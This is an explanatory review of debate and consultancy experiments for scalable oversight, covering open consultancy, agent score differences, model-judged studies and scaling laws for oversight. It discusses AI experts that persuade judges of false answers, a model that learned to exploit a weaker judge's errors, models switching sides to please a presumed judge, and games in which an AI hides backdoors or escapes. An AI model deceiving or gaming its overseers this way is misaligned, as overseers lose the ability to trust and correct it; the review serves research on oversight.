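The scheme also requires the judge to stay sceptical. A judge who learned that the trained consultant was nearly always right would give every answer the maximum reward, and training could no longer correct the consultant. Roger therefore wants the judge to rate each justification as if the answer had been chosen at random. He suggests training a model judge to do this by using the older protocol, assigned consultancy, on similar questions with known answers.

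Later experiments mostly use the name for a weaker baseline. *Confirmation bias* notes that Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose an answer but did not train it to be convincing, and it takes the same approach in its own experiments. The paper agrees with Roger that training would make the baseline harder to beat, but reports that even the untrained version is hard to beat reliably.

### When the judge is inconsistent

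Roger also argues that open consultancy can sometimes outperform debate. His first toy model concerns a judge whose reactions vary at random. Each argument gets a convincingness score, which can be positive or negative. Scores are normally distributed, with mean ε for the true answer and −ε for the false one. Both distributions have the same standard deviation, σ, which is much larger than ε, so random variation nearly hides the true answer's slight advantage.

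Suppose that ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. In a debate, the judge picks the argument with the higher score. The difference between the scores has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the true answer wins 55.6% of the time. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts positive scores and rejects negative ones is right 54.0% of the time. The open consultant is right every time, because it cannot predict how the judge will react to a particular argument and its best policy is therefore to choose the answer with the higher average score, which is always the true one.

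Open consultancy does so well here because training averages over many judgements, while each debate verdict depends on just one. But with these values, the consultant would need about 200 rewards for each kind of answer before the difference between the two average rewards reached twice its standard error.

The model assumes that the variations in the two scores are independent, that the consultant cannot predict them, and that an argument is equally convincing with or without the opposing argument. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic. If the consultant can work out which false arguments succeed with a particular judge, it gets more reward by using them, and further training makes the problem worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from mathematics, in which a lone model trained to win a weaker judge's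 approval for its own solutions learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

A second toy model has a judge who reads only Spanish, and experts who do not know this. A Spanish quotation that supports the true answer convinces the judge completely, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. If such a quotation exists for 5% of the questions, debate gives the right answer on those and on half of the rest, or 52.5% overall. The open consultant again gets every question right, because only the true answer can move the judge above 50%.

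Roger's third case concerns questions that require long reasoning, such as whether a complicated mathematical statement is true. A debater who already has a side to defend takes a risk by doing the calculation in front of the judge, since half of the time the result will support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation before choosing its answer. Roger adds that starting to reason before knowing the conclusion could be a sign of good faith.

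Debate can have some of these advantages too. Roger proposes "distilled debate", in which an expert learns to predict which answer would win a debate on each question, and the predicted winner is the final answer. This averages out the judge's inconsistency in the same way and keeps the benefit of opponents pointing out each other's mistakes, but people no longer have a debate to read for each answer. He also suggests giving the judge an open consultant's reasoning as evidence in an ordinary debate.

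### Michael's defence of the even split

Julian Michael, who led the NYU study, replied in the comments on *Open consultancy*. He agreed that consultants should choose their own answers in practice, but argued that the same applies to debaters. In debate training, he thinks the reward for winning should also influence which answer the model gives. The model would learn to propose the answer most likely to win and then defend it against the next most likely one. Michael calls this the debate version of open consultancy and thinks open consultancy should be compared with it. He thinks a debating model could also reason before choosing its answer.

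He had used the 50/50 split for the narrower purpose of measuring how much useful information each protocol gives the judge. A judge can score well by deferring to a consultant that chooses its own answers and is usually right, but can't do this in a debate between two assigned positions. Higher accuracy under consultancy may then come from knowing which answer the model prefers, rather than from the model's arguments for it.

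An even split also leaves more room to measure improvement. A judge who starts at 50% on a two-option question lacks one bit of information, and a protocol can raise accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. A judge who can rely on an adviser that is right 90% of the time lacks only 0.47 bits, and the protocol can add at most 10 points. Differences within those 10 points would be hard to detect with the few hundred sessions of a human experiment. Michael adds that human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated when the adviser's reliability varies.

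These are good reasons for using the split in an experiment, but they limit what a win for debate means. The 50/50 design removes valuable evidence, the answer the expert would have given, and tests which protocol better makes up for the loss. A win therefore doesn't show whether debate would add anything for a judge who already has that evidence. Michael acknowledged part of this problem. He could imagine consultancy catching up over training even if debate did much better when starting from 50/50 odds. He also expected that judges would stop paying attention once a model became fairly reliable. Concentrating supervision on the cases where the model goes wrong could help, because it would bring the odds back towards 50/50.

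Roger accepted much of this. He had not considered using a debate's outcome as a training reward, and he agreed that debate then has the benefits he had claimed for open consultancy. He also accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers studying how to make debate work. But for researchers who want to know how to use an untrusted expert, he still thought debate should be compared with the best available alternative.

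Roger disagreed about reasoning before answering. A debater could generate chains of reasoning until one supported its side, but he thought this might be a terrible way to argue for a false answer. The debater would often have to add a justification afterwards. He suspected that on some tasks the open consultant's reasoning would be so much stronger as evidence than the opposing arguments that the procedure would hardly count as a debate.

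Kenton and colleagues later ran a simpler form of open debate than Michael's. One debater, the protagonist, defended the answer the model gave when asked directly, and the opponent defended the other answer. The model chose the answer it believed and was not trained to choose the one that would win.

### Is the truth easier to defend without an opponent?

Akbir Khan, lead author on a 2024 study of debates between language models, challenged the assumption that p₁ is greater than p₂. In Khan's view, an argument's persuasiveness depends on the judge and the protocol.

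Khan's example is the square root of 3, which is irrational (no fraction equals it). An expert could write a plausible argument that it is irrational and another that it is rational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and has to choose. The probabilities for the two answers add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. In consultancy, p₁ and p₂ come from separate occasions, so both could be 0.9. Khan sees no reason to assume that the true answer has an advantage in consultancy, because comparing the arguments is what exposes the false one.

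If the false answer is more convincing than the true one, letting the consultant choose lowers accuracy. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8, assigned consultancy is right 40% of the time, and a fully trained open consultant is never right. Khan therefore considers open consultancy a better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use systems that may be working against their developers. In that setting, the danger comes from the system's intentions and the limited budget for checking its work. In scalable oversight, the judge knows less than the expert, which is when a false argument is most likely to convince the judge.

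On average, the NYU results support Roger's position. Judges accepted about 88% of the right answers that human consultants defended and 40% of the wrong ones. When GPT-4 was the consultant, they accepted 74% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. But these judges could demand verified quotations from a story, and GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

Research on persuasion gives Khan more support. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions for a reward while a persuader argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy rose when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases, the model was more persuasive than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed.

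*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) separates listeners by how confident they were beforehand. Models persuaded listeners with little confidence equally well of true and false answers. False answers were relatively less persuasive only to listeners who were already confident of the truth. This suggests that true arguments had an advantage largely because of what listeners already knew, but a judge supervising a more knowledgeable system will often know little. The advantage was also smaller when the persuader was a model rather than a human.

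Roger's condition applies to each question separately, however, so an average cannot show whether it holds. Suppose that the truth is more convincing on 80% of questions and the falsehood on the other 20%, with the truth ahead on average. A consultant that cannot tell which questions are which does best by always defending the truth. One that can will defend the falsehood on the 20% where it is more convincing. Roger expected the models of 2024 to be fairly bad at predicting when a wrong answer would be easier to defend, and so expected honesty to be their best policy on most questions. A more capable model would presumably predict this better, which would weaken the scheme for the systems it is meant to supervise.

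A description of the judge can change which side a model chooses to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models and 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The study first recorded each model's views, then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked the model to choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely changed sides when they were told nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants than as debaters, while the two OpenAI models switched more often as debaters.

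The actual judge was a weaker model instructed to be objective, and consultants convinced it more often when they defended their own views, whether they had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it. So the models tended to choose the side they thought the judge wanted to hear, even though their own views were easier for them to defend. Training might correct this mistake, but if the judge really were biased, training would reward consultants for abandoning their own views to match the judge's. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether consultants are more convincing when they defend true answers than false ones.

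In his reply to Khan, Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, mainly because the interaction between arguments often matters. He also allowed that he might have overstated its superiority to assigned consultancy, and the post now says "usually" instead of "always". He did not accept that the truth has no advantage in consultancy. He wrote that when and on which tasks the interaction starts to matter is an empirical question. He had given open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both other protocols on QuALITY and a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Both predictions assumed a consultant trained by reinforcement learning.

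### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Sudhir and colleagues (2025) object to using judge accuracy as a measure, regardless of the baseline. Their main example is OpenTrust, the protocol whose judge accepts whatever answer the model chooses and so scores well without supervising anything.

Roger's open consultancy also ends with people accepting the model's choice, but only after training in which a sceptical judge rewards the model more for true answers than for false ones. The OpenTrust judge would reward both equally. If the model is honest regardless of these rewards, the accuracy of its final answers cannot distinguish the two protocols.

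Sudhir and colleagues also criticise both of the usual baselines. When the experimenter hides a text, a judge answering alone has less information than a judge hearing a debate, so the comparison is uneven. They argue that comparing debate with assigned consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time. This second criticism is slightly too dismissive, because debate does not always beat consultancy. With GPT-4, NYU's judges were right in 80% of consultancies and 78% of debates.

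An alternative is the agent score difference, log p₁ − log p₂. If p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in natural logarithms. It is positive, so the system does better by defending the truth.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the agent score difference gives the same ranking as judge accuracy. The judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the researchers are scoring, so p₂, the probability of the false answer, is 1 − p₁. The difference is then log p₁ − log (1 − p₁), which rises with the probability the judge gives the true answer. In consultancy, p₁ and p₂ come from separate conversations and need not add up to 1, so protocols with the same accuracy can have different agent score differences.

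| p₁ | p₂ | Accuracy with an even split | Difference of logarithms | Brier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second row could be either a consultancy or a simultaneous debate. In the third row, the judge rejects most true and false answers, but the logarithmic measure is highest because the true answer is three times as convincing as the false one.

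The last column shows the Brier version, which Sudhir and colleagues used in their experiment. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p₁ − p₂), which depends on the same difference as accuracy in assigned consultancy. It therefore ranks debate and consultancy in the same order as the judge's average probability for the correct answer under a 50/50 split. The two measures disagree only when the logarithmic version is used. Which version better describes the incentive depends on the reward used in training. In Roger's scheme, the reward is the probability itself, so p₁ − p₂ is the relevant difference.

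Sudhir and colleagues also use the measure to predict which answer a system would choose. If D is the agent score difference, they set the probability of defending the truth at

q = e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β))

where β determines how closely the choice follows the reward. A very large β gives q = 0.5, as in assigned consultancy. As β approaches zero, the system always defends whichever answer earns more, which is what Roger expects after full training. The two baselines are therefore the two ends of one scale. The next table shows the results for p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, using the logarithmic version.

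| How the consultant chooses | q | Judge's verdict is right | Consultant's choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (very large β) | 0.50 | 60% | 50% |
| Loosely guided by reward (β = 1) | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| Always the better-rewarded answer (β near 0) | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |

At the bottom of the table, the judge's verdicts are worse than the consultant's choices because the judge still rejects a fifth of the true answers. Roger therefore uses the judge for training and takes the consultant's choice as final.

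### A test with grade-school mathematics

Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which never had a calculator. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong solutions, drafting several for each problem and keeping the most plausible. These solutions contained errors of understanding rather than arithmetic errors, which a calculator would have exposed.

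Each expert defended the true answer in one run and the false answer in another. Besides debate and consultancy, the researchers tested a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single argument and cannot ask questions, to represent ordinary RLHF. When the judge answered alone, they scored each expert by how much the judge already agreed with the expert's answer. The measure could range from −2 to 2. The last column converts it into the judge's average probability for the correct answer under an even split, if the software follows the published formula.

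| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier version) | Implied average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate had the highest scores, and neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference. But the judge was already good at these problems, and debate added only three to five percentage points. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and recommend testing more questions and a wider range of models.

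The low scores for consultancy are harder to interpret. Judges tended to believe consultants whichever answer they defended, and the researchers conclude that conversation makes a judge easier to manipulate. But the researchers also told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge, and that neither the answer nor the arguments had to be correct. They asked the other experts for a plausible reading of the problem that would make the assigned answer right, and told them they had an opponent, even in the protocol without one. The low scores could therefore come from the conversation, the freer permission to mislead, or both.

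Sudhir and colleagues also tested whether the incentive grows with the experts' persuasiveness. More persuasive experts had larger agent score differences in debate and in the single-argument protocol, but there was no significant trend in consultancy. Each trend is based on only five points, one for each combination of model and tool, so it provides little support for predictions about far more capable systems.

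The measure works only if models can play a dishonest expert convincingly. If a model lies badly, p₂ is too low and the protocol looks safer than it is. If we take p₁ and p₂ to be the rates at which judges in NYU's study accepted each answer, the logarithmic difference is 0.79 for consultancy with human consultants, 1.66 for debate between skilled humans, and 1.74 for consultancy with GPT-4. Consultancy with a poor liar therefore appears to give a stronger incentive for honesty than skilled human debate, the best protocol in the study.

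An average can also hide rare failures. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should examine the questions with the lowest scores, because one piece of insecure code that passes review could let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

### What each baseline tests

Researchers have since moved towards letting experts choose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues made open consultancy, which allows this choice, their main baseline so that debate would not gain an unfair advantage from being compared with a consultant forced to defend answers it considered false. They also let the critic in their debates agree with the proposed solution.

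| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Judge answering alone | Does help from the expert improve the judge's verdicts at all? |
| Assigned consultancy | Does an opponent help a judge who has no reason to trust the adviser's side? |
| Open consultancy without training | Does the protocol improve on asking one model for its answer and its reasons? |
| Accepting the expert's own answer | Does the judge add anything to the expert's accuracy? |
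| Open consultancy with training | Is debate the better way to get true answers from a system that may be dishonest? |
| Agent score difference | Does the protocol reward an expert more for defending the truth? |

How good a protocol looks depends on what it is compared with. Judges in NYU's human debates were 84% accurate, ten percentage points more than judges in assigned consultancy. But untimed readers had all answered those questions correctly when the dataset was made, so a judge who accepted an honest reader's answer would probably have scored higher. That judge, however, would have had no protection against a dishonest reader.

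## Model judges on one reading task and then on nine tasks

At NYU, people judged every session, and GPT-4 argued too poorly for its debates to show an advantage over consultancy. Two studies from 2024 used language models as both experts and judges, which made it cheap to test several judges and many versions of each protocol. Developers have since replaced all the models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the accuracy figures are dated, but later researchers have built on the studies' designs.

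### Hidden stories, with a floor and a ceiling

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used the QuALITY stories and hid them from the judge. They chose questions in much the same way as the NYU group. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo was both expert and judge, so the experts had more information than the judge but no more skill.

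Debates lasted three rounds. In every round, each debater wrote up to 150 words without seeing the other's new argument. As at NYU, consultants could write twice as much, and software verified the quotations.

The researchers also used best-of-16 sampling to make the experts more persuasive without training them. For each turn, the expert wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge.

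The study measured judges against two baselines, a floor without the story and a ceiling with the whole story.

| Condition | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No story and no help (floor) | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story (ceiling) | 92.5% | 89% |

A protocol's success can then be expressed as the share of the gap it recovers:

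gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the model judge, debate recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63% of the gap, and consultancy 13%. Khan and colleagues report about 60% for debate on a larger set of 400 questions.

The same calculation is less reliable for people. With a ceiling of 89%, debate recovered 97% of the gap. But QuALITY's creators measured that ceiling on all of their hard questions, including some that untimed readers got wrong. Khan and colleagues had removed those questions, so they expected the true ceiling to be higher. If it were 100%, debate would have recovered 70%. The floor is also uncertain. Judges could not see the same question twice, so the researchers measured the floor on a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder to guess.

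### What the human judges added

The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select by accuracy, because that would have required the correct answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

In the static version of each protocol, the judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Debate did better than consultancy in both (p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive). Static and interactive debate had the same accuracy, so letting judges ask questions made no difference. Michael and colleagues had suggested that the 2022 debates failed partly because judges could not ask questions. This result counts against that explanation, though the debaters here were models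 rather than people.

The errors resembled those at NYU. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen its evidence badly, which suggests that better debaters would raise accuracy further.

People were also better than the model at knowing when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts on static debates with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained and 94% of those were correct. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident. Swapping the order of the two answers could reverse its verdict, and sometimes it was more than 98% confident both times. The researchers therefore ran every model judgement in both orders. They also enforced strict word limits, because model judges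 favoured longer arguments even when these were worse.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Training models to win debates will make them more persuasive. This helps the judge only if the added skill benefits a debater more when it defends the truth than when it defends a falsehood.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Players gain points by winning, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win:

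probability that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. Equal ratings give each debater a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated debater a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so researchers can calculate the ratings without knowing which answers are correct. This is useful for oversight, where there may be no answer key.

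The researchers made 20 debaters from four models by varying how many arguments each one could draft or revise before speaking. Each debater played four matches against others and argued both sides of every question. The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones.

Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. In a debate between two copies of the same model, only this advantage affects the judge's accuracy, because the rest of the model's skill helps both sides equally. By the Elo formula, a 200-point advantage makes the judge right 76% of the time. When Khan and colleagues ran such debates on a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

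In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at deception.

One weakness of the finding about debate is that GPT-4 Turbo both judged the debates and selected the most persuasive arguments, so the debaters were adapting to their judge. When a different model selected the arguments, judges became less accurate and the link between accuracy and persuasiveness weakened. The pattern did hold with two other model judges.

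The researchers also tested two weaker debaters with human judges. As expected, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4 Turbo. But the two debaters produced very similar results even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and models are evidently not persuaded by quite the same things.

### How much depends on the hidden text

Khan and colleagues also tested where the judge's gain came from by letting the experts give only arguments, only quotations, or both. Model judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made judges less accurate, because arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. More rounds of debate did not help either. Kenton and colleagues take these results as a sign that verified quotations contributed more than argument on this task, and that rebuttal may have added nothing.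 In 2022, the NYU group had similarly found that excerpts from the story helped judges but arguments did not.

When the team announced the paper online, one reader objected that the abstract overstated the result. The reader argued that debate about a hidden passage was a narrow test because it assumed the judge was as intelligent as the experts and merely lacked a document. Debate had failed in other settings, the reader added, so the paper showed only that it can work in a favourable case. The reader suggested that a more natural test would give a weaker model a physics problem and compare its verdicts after a debate with its own attempt.

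The paper's appendix supports this objection. Before settling on QuALITY, the researchers tried debate without hidden information on ten standard benchmarks, using the same model as judge and debaters. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers also tried Claude 2 as a weaker judge of debates between GPT-4 debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better as a judge than when it answered alone.

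Dan Valentine, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the test was narrow and promised to qualify the abstract, which now names the QuALITY task. He attributed the failures partly to models weaker than GPT-4 being poor judges. He also said that debate mainly added noise when the judge could already answer most questions, and that when it could not, debaters of the same ability as the judge usually lacked the knowledge to argue well. The paper adds that models told to defend a wrong answer in mathematics or science often admitted that it was wrong.

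Valentine did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate, since the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models. But he would think less of debate if debates between next-generation models failed to help a GPT-4 judge on questions where the new models were much better and no information was hidden from the judge. He also pointed out that the team had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY.

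### The same protocols on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader test a few months later, with nine tasks of 128 questions each and about five million model calls.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | The question and answers, but not the text |
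| Nothing hidden | MMLU; TruthfulQA; PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); GSM8K (school mathematics, with solutions written as code); GPQA without the explanation | Everything the experts saw |
| Images | MMMU (university-level questions with pictures) | Everything the experts saw |

In the main comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debaters wrote four drafts of each turn and chose the best.

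Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task. Compared with direct answering, the results were less favourable.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, hidden text | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
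| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The p-values come from permutation tests. The researchers shuffle the labels that show which of two protocols each verdict came from, recalculate the difference in accuracy, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The evidence from GPT-3.5 is modest because it was the only one of the four judges tested on these tasks for which debate was significantly better.

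Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro suggest that debate helps little or not at all when nothing is hidden from the judge.

The image task provides little evidence about supervising a stronger model, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it had to judge itself. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on this task (p = 0.11). The researchers write in the main text that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on the task, but in an appendix they list the task as an exception to the significant differences between debate and consultancy.

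On the tasks with hidden text, all the judges did best when they could read the text. Even a weak model did better with the text than with a debate about it.

### Why debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge

These results are consistent because assigned consultancy can make a judge less accurate than it would be alone. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of questions correctly alone. A consultant defending the right answer raises this to 90%, and one defending the wrong answer lowers it to 40%. If consultants are assigned right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's accuracy under consultancy is 65%. A judge that ignored every debate and kept its own opinion would still score 70%, five points higher than under consultancy.

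A judge that can't see the text, as in QuALITY, is close to guessing when it answers directly, so it loses little if the debate sways it. When nothing is hidden, the judge's unaided answers are better than guesses, and the debate has to correct its mistakes without leading it to abandon right answers.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates without hidden text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen wrongly. Twelve were about PrOntoQA's logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the dishonest debater's case. The main problem on these puzzles was therefore the judge's inability to recognise a valid objection, whereas most errors in the debates about stories came from poor evidence from the honest debater. The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA, and half of the errors there involved ambiguous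 questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its favour.

The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, so the models have less practice judging debates. The researchers suggest that some training in judging might make debate more accurate than direct answering. Showing the judge worked examples, reducing debates to one round, and letting debaters speak in turn made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because the judge then relied on its own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

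Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be judges scoring significantly higher with debate than with direct answering and, on the hidden-text tasks, at least as high as a judge who has the text. They report finding neither. Tests with newer judges have not settled the question. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95% after debate, a drop that was not quite significant. Elasky and colleagues have since tested debate with judges who see both the problem and a proposed solution.

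### Persuasiveness on more than one task

Kenton and colleagues also used the nine tasks to test how debaters' ratings relate to judge accuracy. They rated five debaters from 512 match-ups that included only opening arguments. As in the earlier study, every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer.

On tasks where judges could not see the text, stronger debaters had a slightly larger advantage when defending the truth, and judges were more accurate with them. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together, the advantage did not clearly grow with debater strength, and accuracy hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who can examine the question themselves depend less on debaters. They conclude that the strong relationship in the earlier study may not extend far beyond QuALITY.

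Similarly, best-of-four sampling seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since choosing the most persuasive of four drafts is a simple way to approximate training a model to persuade.

### When the model picks its side

For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues took the existing assigned consultancies and kept those in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they took the existing debates and labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. They then separated the cases in which the model's answer was right from those in which it was wrong.

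In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when the consultant was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider the higher accuracy when the protagonist is wrong especially important for training.

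The results for wrong answers are based on less data than the size of the study suggests. The model was wrong on only about 46 of the questions with hidden text (it got 88% right), 102 of those with nothing hidden (84%) and 37 of those with images (71%).

Judges were more accurate overall with consultancy, because the model was usually right. They did better with open consultancy than with open debate when a text was hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

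### Should the judge have trusted the consultant?

In an online comment on the first version of these results, Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, pointed out that the weaker judges would have scored higher if they had accepted whatever the consultant said.

For example, if a consultant is right 84% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 84%, but a judge who rejects a tenth of its answers at random scores 77.2%, because most of the rejected answers are correct.

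Kenton replied that the comment had prompted the team to check its code, which contained an error. The code had chosen the consultant's side using the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's own, so the "open" consultants had been defending the weaker model's opinions. Once the consultants defended their own answers, the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose above their accuracy in open debate, to about the level of the strong model answering alone. The team corrected the paper.

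The correction made open consultancy look better, but it also showed that the judges added almost nothing to the consultant's own accuracy. Kenton still thought the judge's verdict was the right thing to measure, because the judge would provide the reward during training. The verdicts therefore indicate what the model would learn, whereas the consultant's own accuracy measures how good it already is.

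Roger largely agreed, though he noted that the experiment only came closer to measuring the effects of training. He most wanted researchers to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and see whether it kept defending what it believed or switched to wrong answers that were easier to defend. He also suggested a stricter version with a small extra reward for bad answers, so that if the consultant still learned to be honest, luck could not explain it.

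Open debate could not have scored higher than ordinary debate in this study, because it reused the same transcripts and verdicts with a new label on one side. Kenton said that letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they chose the same one, would probably make a fairer comparison with open consultancy.

### Oversight as a function of the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight deteriorates as the expert's advantage over the judge grows, which a comparison of a few judges with one expert cannot show. They used up to 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who supervises, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat the supervision. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

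Their method has three steps:

1. Many pairs of models play each game, and the results give each model one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini.
2. The researchers plot these ratings against the model's general ability, for which they use its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one.
3. They fit a line to each plot and use the lines to predict how often a Guard of one ability would beat a Houdini of another.

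The lines can be flat at either end, because a model below some level of ability cannot play the game at all, and a model above some higher level already plays as well as the game allows.

Engels and colleagues were particularly interested in oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If both game ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, the probability of success with n equal stages is

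P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

G is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. D is the final system's rating as Houdini minus the first overseer's rating as Guard.

When G is 400 and D is zero, the game itself favours the overseer, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 56% with three. Two stages are best because smaller steps are easier but each one adds another chance to fail. When D is 800 instead, the overseer is badly outmatched, and the probability of success falls from 1% with one stage to about 0.1% with two.

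The next table gives the paper's estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages in each game. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of this size means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | Judges improved, debaters' ratings stayed flat | 51.7% |
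| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improved, attackers stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's lead in this table is misleading because a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, while a random overseer almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate was only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing.

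The estimates also extend beyond the data. The weakest model had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The 400-point figures depend on the fitted lines continuing unchanged beyond that range, and on the stages being independent. The main debate results come from only 20 TruthfulQA questions, and the researchers used another 20 from each of three other datasets. They prompted the models to deceive because they could not retrain most of them. They also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability.

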